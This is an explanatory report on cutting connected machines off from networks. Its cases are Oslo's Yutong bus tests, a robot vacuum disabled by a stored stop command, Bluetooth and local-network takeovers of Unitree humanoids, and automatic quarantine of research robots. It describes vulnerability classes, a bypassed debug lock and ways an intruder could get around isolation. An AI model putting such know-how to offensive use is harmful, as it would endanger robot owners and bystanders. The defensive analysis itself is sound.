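- If the boundary device fails, it blocks traffic instead of letting everything through. The standard calls this "fail close", and it must not interfere with safety systems.

The standard has four security levels, with higher levels for plants that must withstand attackers with more skill and resources. The top two levels require island mode and fail close.

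Staff choose when to enter island mode, but a fail-close boundary can isolate the site without warning. A firewall crash could cut off a warehouse while its robots are mid-route. Anyone installing such a boundary should first find out how the robots respond to a sudden loss of outside services.

The standard also protects "essential functions". ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes the standard, lists these as the safety function, the control function, and the operator's ability to view and manipulate the equipment. In systems that need high availability, security measures must not harm these functions unless a risk assessment supports doing so. *Industrial Communication Networks*, a synopsis from India's standards bureau (BIS), adds that security measures should not be able to disable emergency procedures, and that office security measures often can.

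Island mode can meet this condition in a plant, because the control room is on the island with the equipment. It can also work for a warehouse with a local fleet control room. But cutting off an individual robot removes the operator's ability to see and control it, which is one of the functions the standard protects. The operator would have to show that leaving the robot connected is more dangerous, or provide another way to watch and stop it.

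IEC 62443-3-3 also requires a control system to set its outputs to a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. That state can be no power, the last good value or a fixed value. Any of these may be reasonable for a valve. For a wheeled robot, holding the last good value could keep it driving at 1.5 metres a second, so a fixed speed of zero is much safer. Removing power also works if the brakes engage without it, but a two-legged robot would fall over without power.

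### Checking that the isolation holds

A forgotten cable or leftover rule can reconnect an isolated network without anyone noticing. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore tells operators to check the isolation at the start and to keep checking it. Staff should inspect routing tables, which tell network equipment where to send traffic, for any path between the isolated network and the rest. Monitoring tools should also regularly try to connect in both directions and alert staff if either attempt succeeds.

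A failed ping, the usual test of isolation, does not prove that data can't leave the robot network. A ping sends a message and waits for an answer, so it fails if a firewall blocks only incoming traffic, even though data can still leave. To test for leaks, staff can send numbered messages from the robot network and check whether any reach a computer outside.

*Market Research on IIoT Standard Compliance Monitoring Providers* (2023), a study of automatic checks against the IEC 62443 standards, finds that a monitoring system can confirm a critical network's logical isolation only from inside that network, where it can watch for traffic to outside addresses. Such a system can't confirm physical separation, because network traffic doesn't show who owns the cables. The study also concludes that island mode is hard to verify from traffic and that someone may have to record it by hand.

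Even a monitor in the right place can miss a robot's cellular modem, because the modem sends nothing through the warehouse's switches and doesn't appear in their routing tables or traffic records. Staff would have to remove the SIM card, disconnect the modem or scan for its radio signal. They would also have to check Bluetooth separately on each robot, and repeat the checks whenever a robot returns from repair.

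### What breaks during isolation

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolated systems fall behind on security patches and that outside specialists can see less of what is happening. It also warns that staff carry more data on memory sticks, any of which could be infected, and that the machines that scan the sticks may miss updates too. A robot fleet could face all of these risks at once if technicians take a stick from robot to robot to load a new map. The missed patches matter most when the fleet reconnects, because software that is three months old is then exposed to the internet again.

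Some failures come from services that the isolated systems turn out to share with the office. The directorate's list includes logins, name lookup, digital certificates, storage, backups and time synchronization. These may work for days after the cut and then fail. A 90-day certificate will probably expire during a three-month isolation, and robots that use it to identify themselves to fleet control may then be unable to connect.

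Clocks cause a similar problem. An inexpensive quartz clock typically has an error of about 20 parts per million, which means a computer gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day, or 2.6 minutes in 90 days. After 90 days, two clocks that drift in opposite directions are more than five minutes apart. By default, Microsoft's login service, Active Directory, rejects logins when the clocks differ by more than five minutes. A time server inside the island prevents this, but only a long test or a careful inventory would reveal the need for one.

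Diodes can also fail during isolation if nobody has prepared the link. The directorate warns that a badly deployed diode may drop TCP handshakes, the messages that open a connection. An operator who fits a diode on the day of the incident could lose the telemetry the diode was meant to preserve.

Outside help may also be scarce in a crisis, because many operators compete for the same suppliers, fuel and incident responders. The NCSC advises checking whether contracts let the operator switch from remote support to on-site visits. A warehouse operator whose robot maker has no engineers in the country might wait weeks for a visit.

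Isolation also can't remove an intruder who is already inside. The Australian Signals Directorate pairs isolation with the ability to rebuild vital systems completely, because malicious code may have run before the cut or may start afterwards. Operators need tested offline copies of firmware and settings, and spare equipment nearby. For a robot fleet, this means storing a clean software image for every model instead of relying on the maker's website.

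### Services that can't disconnect completely

The Australian Signals Directorate says complete physical isolation may not be feasible for organisations that depend on internet-facing services or have widely dispersed sites. It tells them to strengthen the boundary around whatever must stay connected and to be ready to rebuild quickly. They can reserve fibres for vital systems if they own the cables. Organisations that rely on a telecommunications carrier should treat its network as hostile and encrypt everything sent over it, using a dedicated device instead of the encryption built into the equipment.

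The directorate counts strong encryption over a shared link as a form of effective isolation. Encryption keeps the carrier, and anyone who has broken into it, from reading or altering commands. But data still flows in both directions, so encryption offers no protection against an intruder in the operator's own control centre, whose forged orders would arrive properly encrypted.

Encryption also doesn't prevent a carrier outage from cutting the link. On 8 July 2026, a nationwide outage at the Australian carrier Telstra interrupted calls and data for millions of users and disrupted regional trains in Victoria, according to iTnews. The directorate advises operators that use carriers to understand how an outage would affect them and to consider an emergency plan.

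Delivery robots and other machines that work on public streets fall into this group. Their operator can't run a private cable to each one, and adding an encryption device takes space and power. They also have no control room beside them where staff can take over manually. Their emergency plan has to cover where each robot will stop when the link fails and how long it will take someone to reach it.

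## Isolating Oslo's buses and a robot vacuum from their manufacturers

City buses also run on public streets and connect through a carrier's network, and the link may belong to the manufacturer rather than the operator. In 2025 an Oslo transport operator looked for ways to disconnect its buses from their manufacturer, and the owner of a robot vacuum had a similar dispute with its maker. Neither had found an intruder. The bus operator worried about what the manufacturer, or someone who had broken into the manufacturer's systems, could do through an ordinary update channel. The vacuum's owner didn't want his data collected.

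A manufacturer's link is awkward to cut because it also delivers repairs. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, ask whether Norway's buses would keep working if their manufacturer and its digital suppliers were on the opposing side in a geopolitical crisis. Breivik works for ITS Norway, a transport technology association, and Tjomsland works for the University of South-Eastern Norway. Advisers from the university presented the Oslo findings at a traffic conference.

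### Two buses inside a mountain

In the summer of 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. The engineers worked inside a mountain, where rock blocks radio signals, so nobody outside could interfere with the buses.

Ruter wanted to know whether the buses could spy on people and whether a supplier could interfere with them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the cameras have no internet connection and so can't send images out. But Breivik and Tjomsland write that connected vehicles typically report their position and system status, and could also collect sound, nearby Wi-Fi networks and the identity numbers of phones. The operator has to trust the maker about what it collects.

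The VDL bus can't receive over-the-air updates, so a technician has to connect to it physically, according to Møller in *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses*. Yutong can update and diagnose its bus remotely. A Romanian SIM card connects the bus to the mobile network, and through that connection Yutong can reach the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

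Ruter had found a path to the power controls, but it reported no shutdown. Jalopnik's *Norway Discovers Its Chinese-Made Buses Can Be Remotely Turned Off* goes further than Ruter's own statement, reporting that the drive system can be shut down remotely even while the bus is moving. Ruter told the Associated Press that nobody can drive the buses remotely (*Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback*, Associated Press in Fortune, 2025).

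Yutong said remote intervention was technically impossible, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*, citing The Straits Times. Pelican, which sells Yutong buses in the UK, said more narrowly that the remote systems could schedule the air conditioning but could not accelerate, steer or brake. Pelican and Ruter could both be right, because a bus also stops if its battery no longer supplies the motor. Yutong's denial conflicts with Ruter's conclusion, and only a demonstration on a real bus would settle the disagreement.

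These buses have human drivers, so a remote shutdown would probably strand passengers more often than injure them. The larger danger is that many buses could stop at once. The car news site Carscoops reports that about 850 of Norway's roughly 1,300 electric buses are Yutongs. If they all accept remote updates, a single bad update could disable most of the country's electric buses. However, GPS News' *Chinese buses have major security flaw, says Oslo operator* (2025) reports that it was unclear how many of Ruter's roughly 300 Chinese electric buses had the flaw.

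The bad update could also come from an intruder. Experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese software update platform that lists Yutong as a customer. Ruter says the provider has since fixed them, but an intruder who found them first might have reached the buses without Yutong's knowledge.

### Why a single path is easy to cut

Ruter says the Yutong bus's systems have little integration and that only one route connects its critical functions to the outside world. Blocking that route cuts the manufacturer off from the battery controls. The rest of the bus should keep working because little else depends on the connection, and staff have only one place to check afterwards.

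Extra paths make it more likely that someone will miss one. Suppose a workshop has a 95% chance of finding and closing any given path. It would fully isolate 95% of buses that have one path, but only 77% of buses that have five (0.95⁵).

Ruter's experts compare the functions of today's buses to those of a 2016 car, and they expect the risk to grow as buses gain driver assistance and autonomy. Breivik and Tjomsland give the example of a system that limits speed by GPS position, which puts software that only the maker controls between the driver and the vehicle. If such a system fetched its speed limits from the maker's servers, an isolated bus might apply outdated limits or be held to a very low speed. The operator would then have to give up a safety feature to isolate the bus. Ruter wants to set its requirements before such buses arrive.

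Even current buses may have more than one route. Breivik and Tjomsland point out that Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite signals can affect a modern vehicle without using its SIM card. A maker can also build the SIM's function into a chip on a circuit board (an eSIM), where a mechanic might not find it. They are writing about connected vehicles in general and don't claim that the Yutong bus had a hidden eSIM. But Ruter examined one new Yutong bus, and a later delivery could contain different parts.

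### Removing the SIM, filtering or delaying

Press reports conflict on whether Ruter took the SIM cards out of its buses. Carscoops reported that Ruter was removing them. Jalopnik reported that Ruter had considered removing them but decided against it because other necessary systems might suffer. Jalopnik didn't name those systems.

Breivik and Tjomsland write that the 2025 test never demonstrated SIM removal. They are the best source on this point because Tjomsland's university helped present the results. The test produced only a proposal to isolate or disconnect the communication module, which contains the SIM, as a possible defence against incoming data. Cecilie Kroglund, a Norwegian state secretary, said there were no grounds for calling SIM removal effective. In September 2026, Breivik and Tjomsland expected the idea to be tested that autumn and warned that it would not be so simple.

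There is no good evidence that Ruter removed SIMs from buses in service, and no reliable list of the functions a bus would lose without one. Remote diagnostics and over-the-air updates would stop if they had no other connection. Operators also use vehicle data to predict breakdowns and run passenger apps, so those services might suffer, depending on which link carries the data.

Ruter announced two milder measures. It is developing firewalls to keep control local, and it is introducing a way to delay signals to the bus so that Ruter can examine updates before they arrive.

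| Measure | Can the maker still reach the power controls? | What the operator gives up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the SIM or disconnecting its module | Not over that link | Remote diagnostics and updates, and possibly telemetry | Another radio or a hidden eSIM |
| Local firewall | Only if the rules let the traffic through | Little, if the rules are right | It may be unable to read encrypted traffic |
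| Delaying updates | Yes, but later | Quick security fixes | The operator may be unable to tell what an update does |

A firewall could put the bus in transmit-only mode. It would need to run on a separate device between the modem and the power controls, where the manufacturer's updates couldn't reach it.

Encryption limits both of Ruter's measures. According to Breivik and Tjomsland, the manufacturer controls the update process, encrypts it and protects it with intellectual property rights, so the operator can't inspect it. A firewall can still sort encrypted traffic by address, time and volume. But if a routine diagnostic request and a command to cut the power travel through the same encrypted connection, the operator has to allow both or block both.

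An operator that can't read a delayed update could still test it on one bus, running that bus around the depot for a week before releasing the update to the rest. This would catch many honest mistakes, such as the faulty over-the-air update that, as Jalopnik recalls, disabled many hybrid Jeep Wranglers. It would work less well against sabotage, because malicious code can wait for a date or a signal that the trial doesn't include. The trial also leaves any security holes the update would fix open for another week.

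Delay does even less against a direct stop command. Unless someone recognises the command and deletes it, the bus simply stops later.

For everyday use, a firewall and a delay seem a reasonable combination, since they still let the maker's repairs through. In an incident, disconnecting the communication module is the stronger response, and a bus with a driver can tolerate it better than many robots can. The driver can still brake and pull over, so the bus can reach a safe state without the maker's link.

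### What Norway, Denmark and the UK did next

Norway's transport ministry put forward proposals in August 2026, and the consultation ran until 19 November. Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026) describes two of them. Public buyers would get security guidance for ordering buses and could depart from the zero-emission requirement where security or emergency planning made it necessary. The ministry has not banned any manufacturer.

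The exemption might help a county that can't find an electric bus from a supplier it trusts. But it wouldn't remove the need for isolation, because a diesel bus can also have a modem and receive remote updates. Breivik and Tjomsland object that digital vulnerabilities have nothing to do with the type of fuel.

Ruter wants to buy more European buses. It has postponed its zero-emission target by three years because of bad roads, and Viseth (2026) notes in *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa* that the delay could give it more time to choose them.

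The Danish transport company Movia, which has 262 Yutong buses, released an assessment by the consultancy EY on 16 September 2026. According to EconoTimes, EY found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others, and Yutong's paperwork on software updates met every criterion. EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus. Its result is compatible with Ruter's, since a manufacturer can fully document an update channel and still be able to reach the battery through it.

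Movia still wants clearer contract terms on remote access, software updates and the reporting of security incidents. Hemmer-Hansen (2026), in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*, reported on 27 September that the company would tighten security because someone could use an internet connection to disable many electric buses on Danish roads. Movia estimated in August 2025 that choosing European electric buses over Chinese ones in future tenders would add 13 to 26 million kroner a year to its costs.

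The UK government relies on buses being updated in a workshop rather than remotely. *Buses* (Lightwood, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, explains that the government introduced two UN vehicle regulations in November 2025, one on cybersecurity and one on software updates. In May 2026 the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, wrote to a parliamentary committee about the roughly 600 Yutong buses in England, about 2% of all buses there. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarises her letter. Technicians update these buses in a garage, and the vehicle approval agency judged this arrangement to be in line with the government's expectations. Pelican adds that it needs written permission from the customer for each update.

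Installing updates in the workshop gives a Yutong bus in England much the same protection as the VDL bus in Oslo, but it takes time. If Yutong issued four updates a year and each took an hour, 600 buses would need 2,400 hours of work a year. Pelican's remark about scheduling the air conditioning also suggests that at least some of the buses have a remote link. If so, the protection may depend only on a promise not to send updates over that link, which is weaker than making the bus unable to accept them remotely.

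### The vacuum that stopped after its owner blocked its reports

An engineer named Harishankar monitored the network traffic of his iLife A11 robot vacuum and found that it was constantly sending the manufacturer logs and telemetry he had not agreed to share. According to Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum*, he blocked the addresses of the telemetry servers on his home network and left the firmware and update servers reachable. This seems a sensible compromise, since it kept his data at home and let the vacuum receive security fixes.

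The vacuum worked for a few days and then wouldn't turn on. He sent it to the service centre, where it ran normally. At home it worked for a few more days and failed again. After several such trips, the service centre refused to take it back, saying the warranty had run out.

He then took it apart and found a small Linux computer and a debugging connection that gave full control of it without a password. The maker had left out a file so that the connection dropped soon after start-up, but he got around this easily. He found a command in the logs timestamped at the moment the vacuum had stopped. He reversed the command and restarted the machine, and it worked. He eventually ran it entirely offline. Hackaday, an electronics site, adds that he wrote his own software to read the sensors and drive the motors from his own computers.

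Harishankar concluded that the vacuum had received a remote "kill command", sent either as a deliberate punishment or by an automatic rule. This explains the service centre's results, because the technicians reset the firmware, which removed the command, and tested the vacuum on a network that let it report to the maker.

All of this comes from one engineer, whose account Tom's Hardware and Hackaday both retell without a reply from iLife. The matching timestamp is good evidence that the command stopped the vacuum, but weaker evidence about where it came from. The vacuum's own software could have issued the command after several days of failed reports, and the machine would still have worked at the service centre and failed at home.

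Harishankar could have tested this by resetting the vacuum and blocking all of its traffic, not just the telemetry. If it kept working for weeks, the stop command must have been coming from outside. An onboard timer would be the likelier cause if it still stopped after a few days. The difference matters when isolating such a machine, because full isolation protects against a remote command but would set off a timer.

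If the command was remote, the partial block was the worst choice for keeping the vacuum running. It stopped the reports, which could have triggered the command, but left open the update servers, through which the command could arrive. The vacuum was close to receive-only mode with respect to the maker, though it still had to send requests to the update servers, and those requests could carry other data. Blocking the update servers too would have kept out the command, but also security fixes.

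Blocking them after the vacuum had stopped would not have revived it, because the command was already stored on the machine. Likewise, pulling out a bus's SIM card would not undo a bad update that the bus had already installed. A stored clean copy of the software helps only if the operator can load it. Harishankar could get into his vacuum only because the maker had secured it so poorly, and better security would have kept out intruders and probably him too.

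### Who controls the link, and how long the machine runs without it

The vacuum used its owner's Wi-Fi, so he could block any address at his router in minutes. But he had no say over the software or the servers, and no bargaining power with a company that had sold him a $300 appliance. The Yutong bus connects through its own SIM card, and its traffic never passes through Ruter's network, so Ruter has to fit equipment to the bus or open it up to block that traffic. Unlike the vacuum's owner, though, Ruter buys in large numbers and can write its demands into the next contract.

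The two machines may also respond differently when they can't contact their manufacturers. The Yutong bus could still move inside the mountain with no outside signal, and Ruter considers it easy to isolate. The vacuum stopped, but only after several days. A short test in a mine would not reveal a bus that would stop after several days because of a timer, an expired licence or a certificate that needs renewing.

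A bus operator can test whether a bus will keep working while isolated by disconnecting one and keeping it in normal service for as long as a real isolation might last. Australia's cyber agency asks vital services to plan for three months, so the trial would last three months and be repeated after major software updates. The contract could also require the maker to disclose every function that depends on its servers and to supply software that the operator can reinstall without those servers.

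## Unitree's humanoid robots and the channels that remain when the internet is cut

Ruter considered its Yutong bus easy to isolate because only one route led to the critical functions. Unitree's G1 humanoid has several such routes, and some of them, including Bluetooth, stay open when the owner cuts only the internet connection. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers showed that a stranger nearby could take over a G1 by Bluetooth and that one compromised robot could then take over another.

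Unitree sells more humanoids than any other company. *The Robots Cometh* (Campbell, 2026) puts its 2025 shipments at more than 5,500, over a quarter of the world market. About three-quarters of its humanoid sales that year went to universities, research institutions and individual developers, according to humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*. A laboratory may have several of these robots in the same room.

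### The 2025 Bluetooth flaw

The owner of a new Unitree robot uses Bluetooth to give it the Wi-Fi password. On 20 September 2025, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that the robots did too little to check who was sending these set-up messages and what they contained. Anyone in range could take complete control of the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). *Cybersecurity AI*, which the two wrote with Mayoral-Vilches, adds the R1 humanoid. One flaw affected so many models because they share firmware, according to the vulnerability database of NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

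Makris and Finisterre warned that a compromised robot could search for others in Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. Spread over Bluetooth bypasses the building's network, so a firewall can't stop it. However, their published demonstration only restarted a robot. According to TechRadar's *Calm down everyone*, real-world spread would depend on how owners configure, patch and use their robots.

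The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May and say the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to users "in the near future".

### Two more flaws in 2026

On 27 August 2026, security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take full control of the computer that runs a G1's movement. Both affect firmware up to version 1.5.2 on the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists separately from the standard G1. *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, describes an attack over the local network that needs no login. The other attack starts over Bluetooth, and VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates it as high severity. Either attack works alone, so turning off Bluetooth does not protect the robot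 from an intruder on its local network.

Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes Laflamme's warning that an intruder could disable collision detection and other safety checks on a robot weighing about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). Laflamme also showed the Bluetooth attack passing from one G1 to another. His demonstration used only two robots in one room, so it shows that the attack can spread, but not how fast or how far it would spread through a building with dozens of them.

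Unitree responded faster than in 2025. The Bluetooth attack relied on the company's cloud service, which gave a robot's secret key to any Unitree account without checking that the account owned the robot. Unitree added that check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. The flaws in the robot itself needed new firmware, and on 28 August The Hacker News could not confirm which version fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

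Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. It reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked this himself, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), published on 4 December.

### What the G1 sent to outside servers

A G1 can also leak data without an intruder. *Cybersecurity AI* describes a ten-minute recording, made on 9 September 2025, of the status reports that the robot sends every 300 seconds. Each report was about 4.6 kilobytes, which adds up to roughly 1.3 megabytes a day. The robot connected to the servers within five seconds of starting up and restored any broken connection within seconds.

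The study also gives much higher traffic rates for the two server connections, 1.03 and 0.39 megabits a second. The higher rate would amount to about 11 gigabytes a day, which is thousands of times more than the recorded reports and enough for compressed video. The G1 has microphones, a camera, a laser scanner and software for streaming video to a cloud service, but the researchers say their inspection was too limited to confirm that sound, images or maps left the robot. Owners can check which figure is closer for their own G1 by measuring its outgoing traffic at the router for a day, since the recorded reports would add up to only about 1 megabyte.

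In a September 2025 statement, Unitree promised to address "network-related issues" but gave no details. The company had said more that spring, when it answered criticism of a remote-access service on its older Go1 robot dog. In a statement carried by TechBullion, it said it would not obtain user data without permission and that its update servers for overseas robots were not in mainland China.

Mayoral-Vilches, however, places the G1's servers within China's network infrastructure. Both accounts may be true, because a Chinese company can run servers abroad. Unitree's assurance about permission is harder to reconcile with a robot that starts sending data, without notice, seconds after its owner turns it on.

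### Isolating one of five robots

Take a university laboratory with five G1 EDUs on the same Wi-Fi. One of them starts contacting an internet address that nobody recognises. It is seated at the time, so it won't fall when staff cut its link or power. Staff could isolate it in five steps:

| Step | What it prevents | What remains possible | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block its internet access | Telemetry, remote commands and leaks through the laboratory's router | Spread to the other robots by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth | The intruder's live traffic |
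| Remove it from Wi-Fi | Contact with other devices on the laboratory's network | Bluetooth, cables and the robot's own Wi-Fi signal | Network traffic between the robots |
| Disable Bluetooth | Takeover by short-range radio, if the setting holds | The robot's own Wi-Fi signal, and planted code that turns Bluetooth back on | Logs that staff overwrite while changing settings |
| Move it out of range or shield it | Radio contact with the other robots and nearby phones | Movement, recording and planted code | Anything that planted code deletes when it loses contact |
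| Power it down | Movement, recording and transmission | Planted code that runs at the next start | Running programs, open connections and keys held in memory |

Staff should record a minute or two of the robot's traffic before blocking its internet access, unless it may be leaking something sensitive. After the block, the router can log the robot's failed attempts to reconnect, including the addresses it tries, but not the data it would have sent. An intruder who controls the robot's Wi-Fi settings could get around the block by connecting the robot to a phone's hotspot.

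Removing the robot from Wi-Fi also protects the other robots' sensor data. *Cybersecurity AI* found that a G1 shares unencrypted sound, video and laser scans over the local network, so a compromised device on that network could collect them. But the G1 also acts as a Wi-Fi access point (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*). An intruder can use the local-network flaw through that access point or an Ethernet cable. Staff therefore need to unplug any cable and check for phones, laptops or other robots connected directly to the suspect one.

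The suspect robot also has the Wi-Fi password stored, so the laboratory has to change it. The other four robots would then need the new password, which is usually sent over Bluetooth, and staff are about to turn Bluetooth off. It is safer to leave all four offline until they have new firmware.

It is best to turn off Bluetooth on the four other robots first. An intruder who controls the suspect robot can turn its Bluetooth back on, but can use it to take over only robots that accept the connection.

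Moving the suspect robot next door may not isolate it. According to humanoid.guide, the 2025 attack had a range of about 30 metres, and an attacker with a better antenna could probably reach further. Staff should move the robot on a trolley instead of making it walk, and choose a route that avoids other Unitree robots.

A shielded enclosure can replace distance, but a weak one gives false confidence. Radio power falls with the square of distance in open space, so a shield that blocks 99% of the power only cuts the range to a tenth, from 30 metres to 3, which could still reach a robot at the next bench. Blocking 99.99% would cut the range to 30 centimetres. Unlike powering down, shielding keeps the contents of the robot's memory intact for an investigator.

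Powering down the robot stops everything while it stays off. Makris warned that an intruder could plant code in the start-up routine, so anyone who turns the robot back on to examine it should shield it first.

All five steps deal with one robot, but the compromise may already have spread to others. In a room of five robots, removing the suspect reduces the number of pairs that could infect each other from ten to six. Staff should treat the other four robots as exposed and power them down or keep them apart, even though this stops the laboratory's work.

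The steps run from least to most disruptive, which suits a robot that is only sending odd traffic. They are too slow if the robot is moving dangerously or spreading the attack by Bluetooth, because the first two steps stop neither. A laboratory with nobody trained to examine a robot's memory loses little by powering it down early. For most owners, making sure the robot can't fall and then turning it off is probably the best first response.

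### Getting the fix to an isolated robot

A robot cut off from its maker can't download the update that would make it safe to reconnect. An owner who took a G1 EDU offline on the day of Laflamme's disclosure would have missed the new firmware released five days later. Reconnecting also lets the robot send its status reports again, and Mayoral-Vilches found that the update service can receive commands as well as software.

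For the four robots with no signs of compromise, staff can limit the exposure by updating them one at a time, out of radio range of each other. Each would join a temporary network that allows traffic only to Unitree's update servers. The robot will send out some telemetry during the update, but it can go offline again afterwards.

The suspect robot needs different treatment because, as Makris told IEEE Spectrum, planted code can block new firmware without the owner knowing. Such code could also display the new version number while the old software keeps running, so a success message is weak evidence that the update worked. The laboratory would have to erase the robot and install a clean copy of the software by cable, or send the robot back to Unitree.

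An update package needs checking even if it arrives on a memory stick. In February 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) warned that someone could alter Unitree's update packages and the robots would still accept them as genuine. The advisory covered all the models Unitree then sold. It said there was no publicly documented way to insert altered packages into the update process, but an owner who downloads a package from an unofficial site risks installing an altered one. It is safer to get the package from Unitree and confirm its digital fingerprint through a separate channel, if the company will provide one.

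Some fixes protect isolated robots without any download. Unitree's July 2026 change to its cloud service made the Bluetooth attack harder on every G1 EDU, including those that were offline, because the attacker, not the robot, had to use the service. The change doesn't protect a robot whose key an attacker already has, and it doesn't repair the flaws inside the robot.

Many known robot flaws have no confirmed fix. In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a database of known flaws. The database had evidence of a fix for 127 of 255 robot flaws, compared with 90% of those in AI software, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Some of the other robot flaws may have undocumented fixes. New flaws also keep appearing. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists a critical one in the Go2, published on 24 October, with no known attacks.

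Governments can cut robots off from updates too. On 28 July 2026, the US communications regulator (FCC, 2026) added foreign-produced mobile robots, including humanoid and four-legged ones, to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. *Гуманоидов из Китая уличили в шпионаже и объявили угрозой нацбезопасности* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the security assessment behind the decision cites the 2025 Unitree flaws as an example. But the listing applies to robots from any foreign country, unless the US Department of War has approved them.

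The FCC's decision keeps new models off the US market but does not contain robots already there. Shops can still sell models the FCC authorised earlier, and owners can keep using theirs. Under existing FCC rules, the listing would also have blocked software updates for those older models. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lifted that ban the same day, allowing security fixes until at least 1 January 2029.

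### Advice for owners and its limits

Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to connect Unitree robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to turn off Bluetooth. Both steps are easy and worth taking before an incident. An isolated network keeps a compromised robot away from office computers, and turning off Bluetooth closes the route used in both the 2025 and 2026 takeovers.

If all five G1s share the separate network, an intruder who has broken into one can still try the local-network flaw on the other four. Many access points have a setting that stops devices on the same Wi-Fi from exchanging data, which would block this attack. It may also stop a phone app from controlling a robot directly, so owners should test it first. The setting doesn't affect the access point inside each robot.

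Many owners may be unable to turn off Bluetooth. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which suggests that the ordinary settings aren't enough. An owner who does turn it off may have to turn it on again to change the Wi-Fi network, preferably well away from other people and robots.

The advice also suits a laboratory better than a robot that works in public. Makris was concerned that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2 vulnerable to the 2025 attack. A police robot on a busy street passes many strangers within Bluetooth range, and its handlers can't put their devices on a separate network or keep them 30 metres away.

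## Experiments in automatic quarantine of robots

Staff may need several minutes to isolate a robot by hand, and an attack can spread through a fleet in that time. Researchers have therefore built systems that automatically move a suspect robot to a network segment where it can't reach healthy robots. Others have worked on switching off only the affected parts of a robot. Software can do both, but there is much less evidence that it can identify which robot to isolate, or that a moving robot will behave safely afterwards.

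### Three TurtleBots and a block-all rule

Microsegmentation divides a network into small zones, sometimes one per device, and sets rules for what may pass between them. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, an April 2026 guide for industrial sites, treats it as a finer version of the separation that plants have used for decades. In a dynamic system, software moves a device to another zone when the device's condition changes.

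In *Implementation of Dynamic Microsegmentation for a Multi-Robot Network*, Raval, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried automatic quarantine at Texas A&M University with three TurtleBots, which are small wheeled research robots. A desktop computer controlled them. The robots and the computer shared a local network with a Gatekeeper, a device from the security company ColorTokens that enforces the rules. ColorTokens helped fund the study and employs one of the authors.

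Each device had one label for its role and another that recorded whether it was infected. Healthy robots could communicate with the controller and each other, while infected robots could not communicate with anything. A script on the controller repeated these steps:

1. Fetch the list of devices and their labels from ColorTokens' cloud service.
2. Change the infection label to "yes" for any robot reported as compromised.
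3. Have the cloud service move that robot to the quarantine zone and send new rules to the Gatekeeper, without asking a person.
4. Change the label back to "no" once the threat has gone, which returns the robot to the healthy zone.

The researchers marked all three robots as infected. The new rules reached the Gatekeeper within one cycle of the script, which runs every five minutes by default. The controller then sent 17 pings to a quarantined robot and received no replies, and a remote login attempt also failed. After the researchers cleared the labels, the robots could communicate again without a restart.

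Raval and colleagues don't give the delay in seconds. If the script detects a new infection only on its next run, the delay would average two and a half minutes and could reach five. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers 450 metres in five minutes. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, proposes much stricter targets: isolation within 10 seconds of detection, and no more than one further robot compromised within 30 seconds of the first.

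The delay matters most when an attack spreads by itself. If each compromised robot took over one more every 30 seconds, the number would double each time, and a fleet of 60 would be compromised within three minutes, possibly before the script ran again. Users can shorten the cycle, but the study reports no test of a faster one.

### What the TurtleBot test left out

The researchers assigned the infections themselves and left out the intrusion detector so that they could test the isolation separately. The study therefore gives no rate of missed attacks or false alarms. In the intended design, a detector on the robot sets the infection label, so an intruder who controls the robot might be able to keep the label at "no".

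Raval and colleagues write that healthy devices kept working during the quarantine, but they had marked every robot as infected, so the controller was the only healthy device left. A more useful test would quarantine one robot, then check that it can't reach the other two and that those two can still work together.

Failed pings in the connection tests don't prove on their own that a quarantined robot can't send data out. The Gatekeeper controls only the network it manages, so it would not stop an attack that spreads by Bluetooth, like the one on the Unitree robots.

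For a moving robot, the biggest problem is that the rule also cut off the controller, which could no longer tell the robots to stop. The study doesn't report whether the robots were moving or what they did after the cut. *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at the same university in which a TurtleBot veered off its planned path after losing its Wi-Fi link in a staged attack. A quarantine that stops the same stream of commands could have the same effect.

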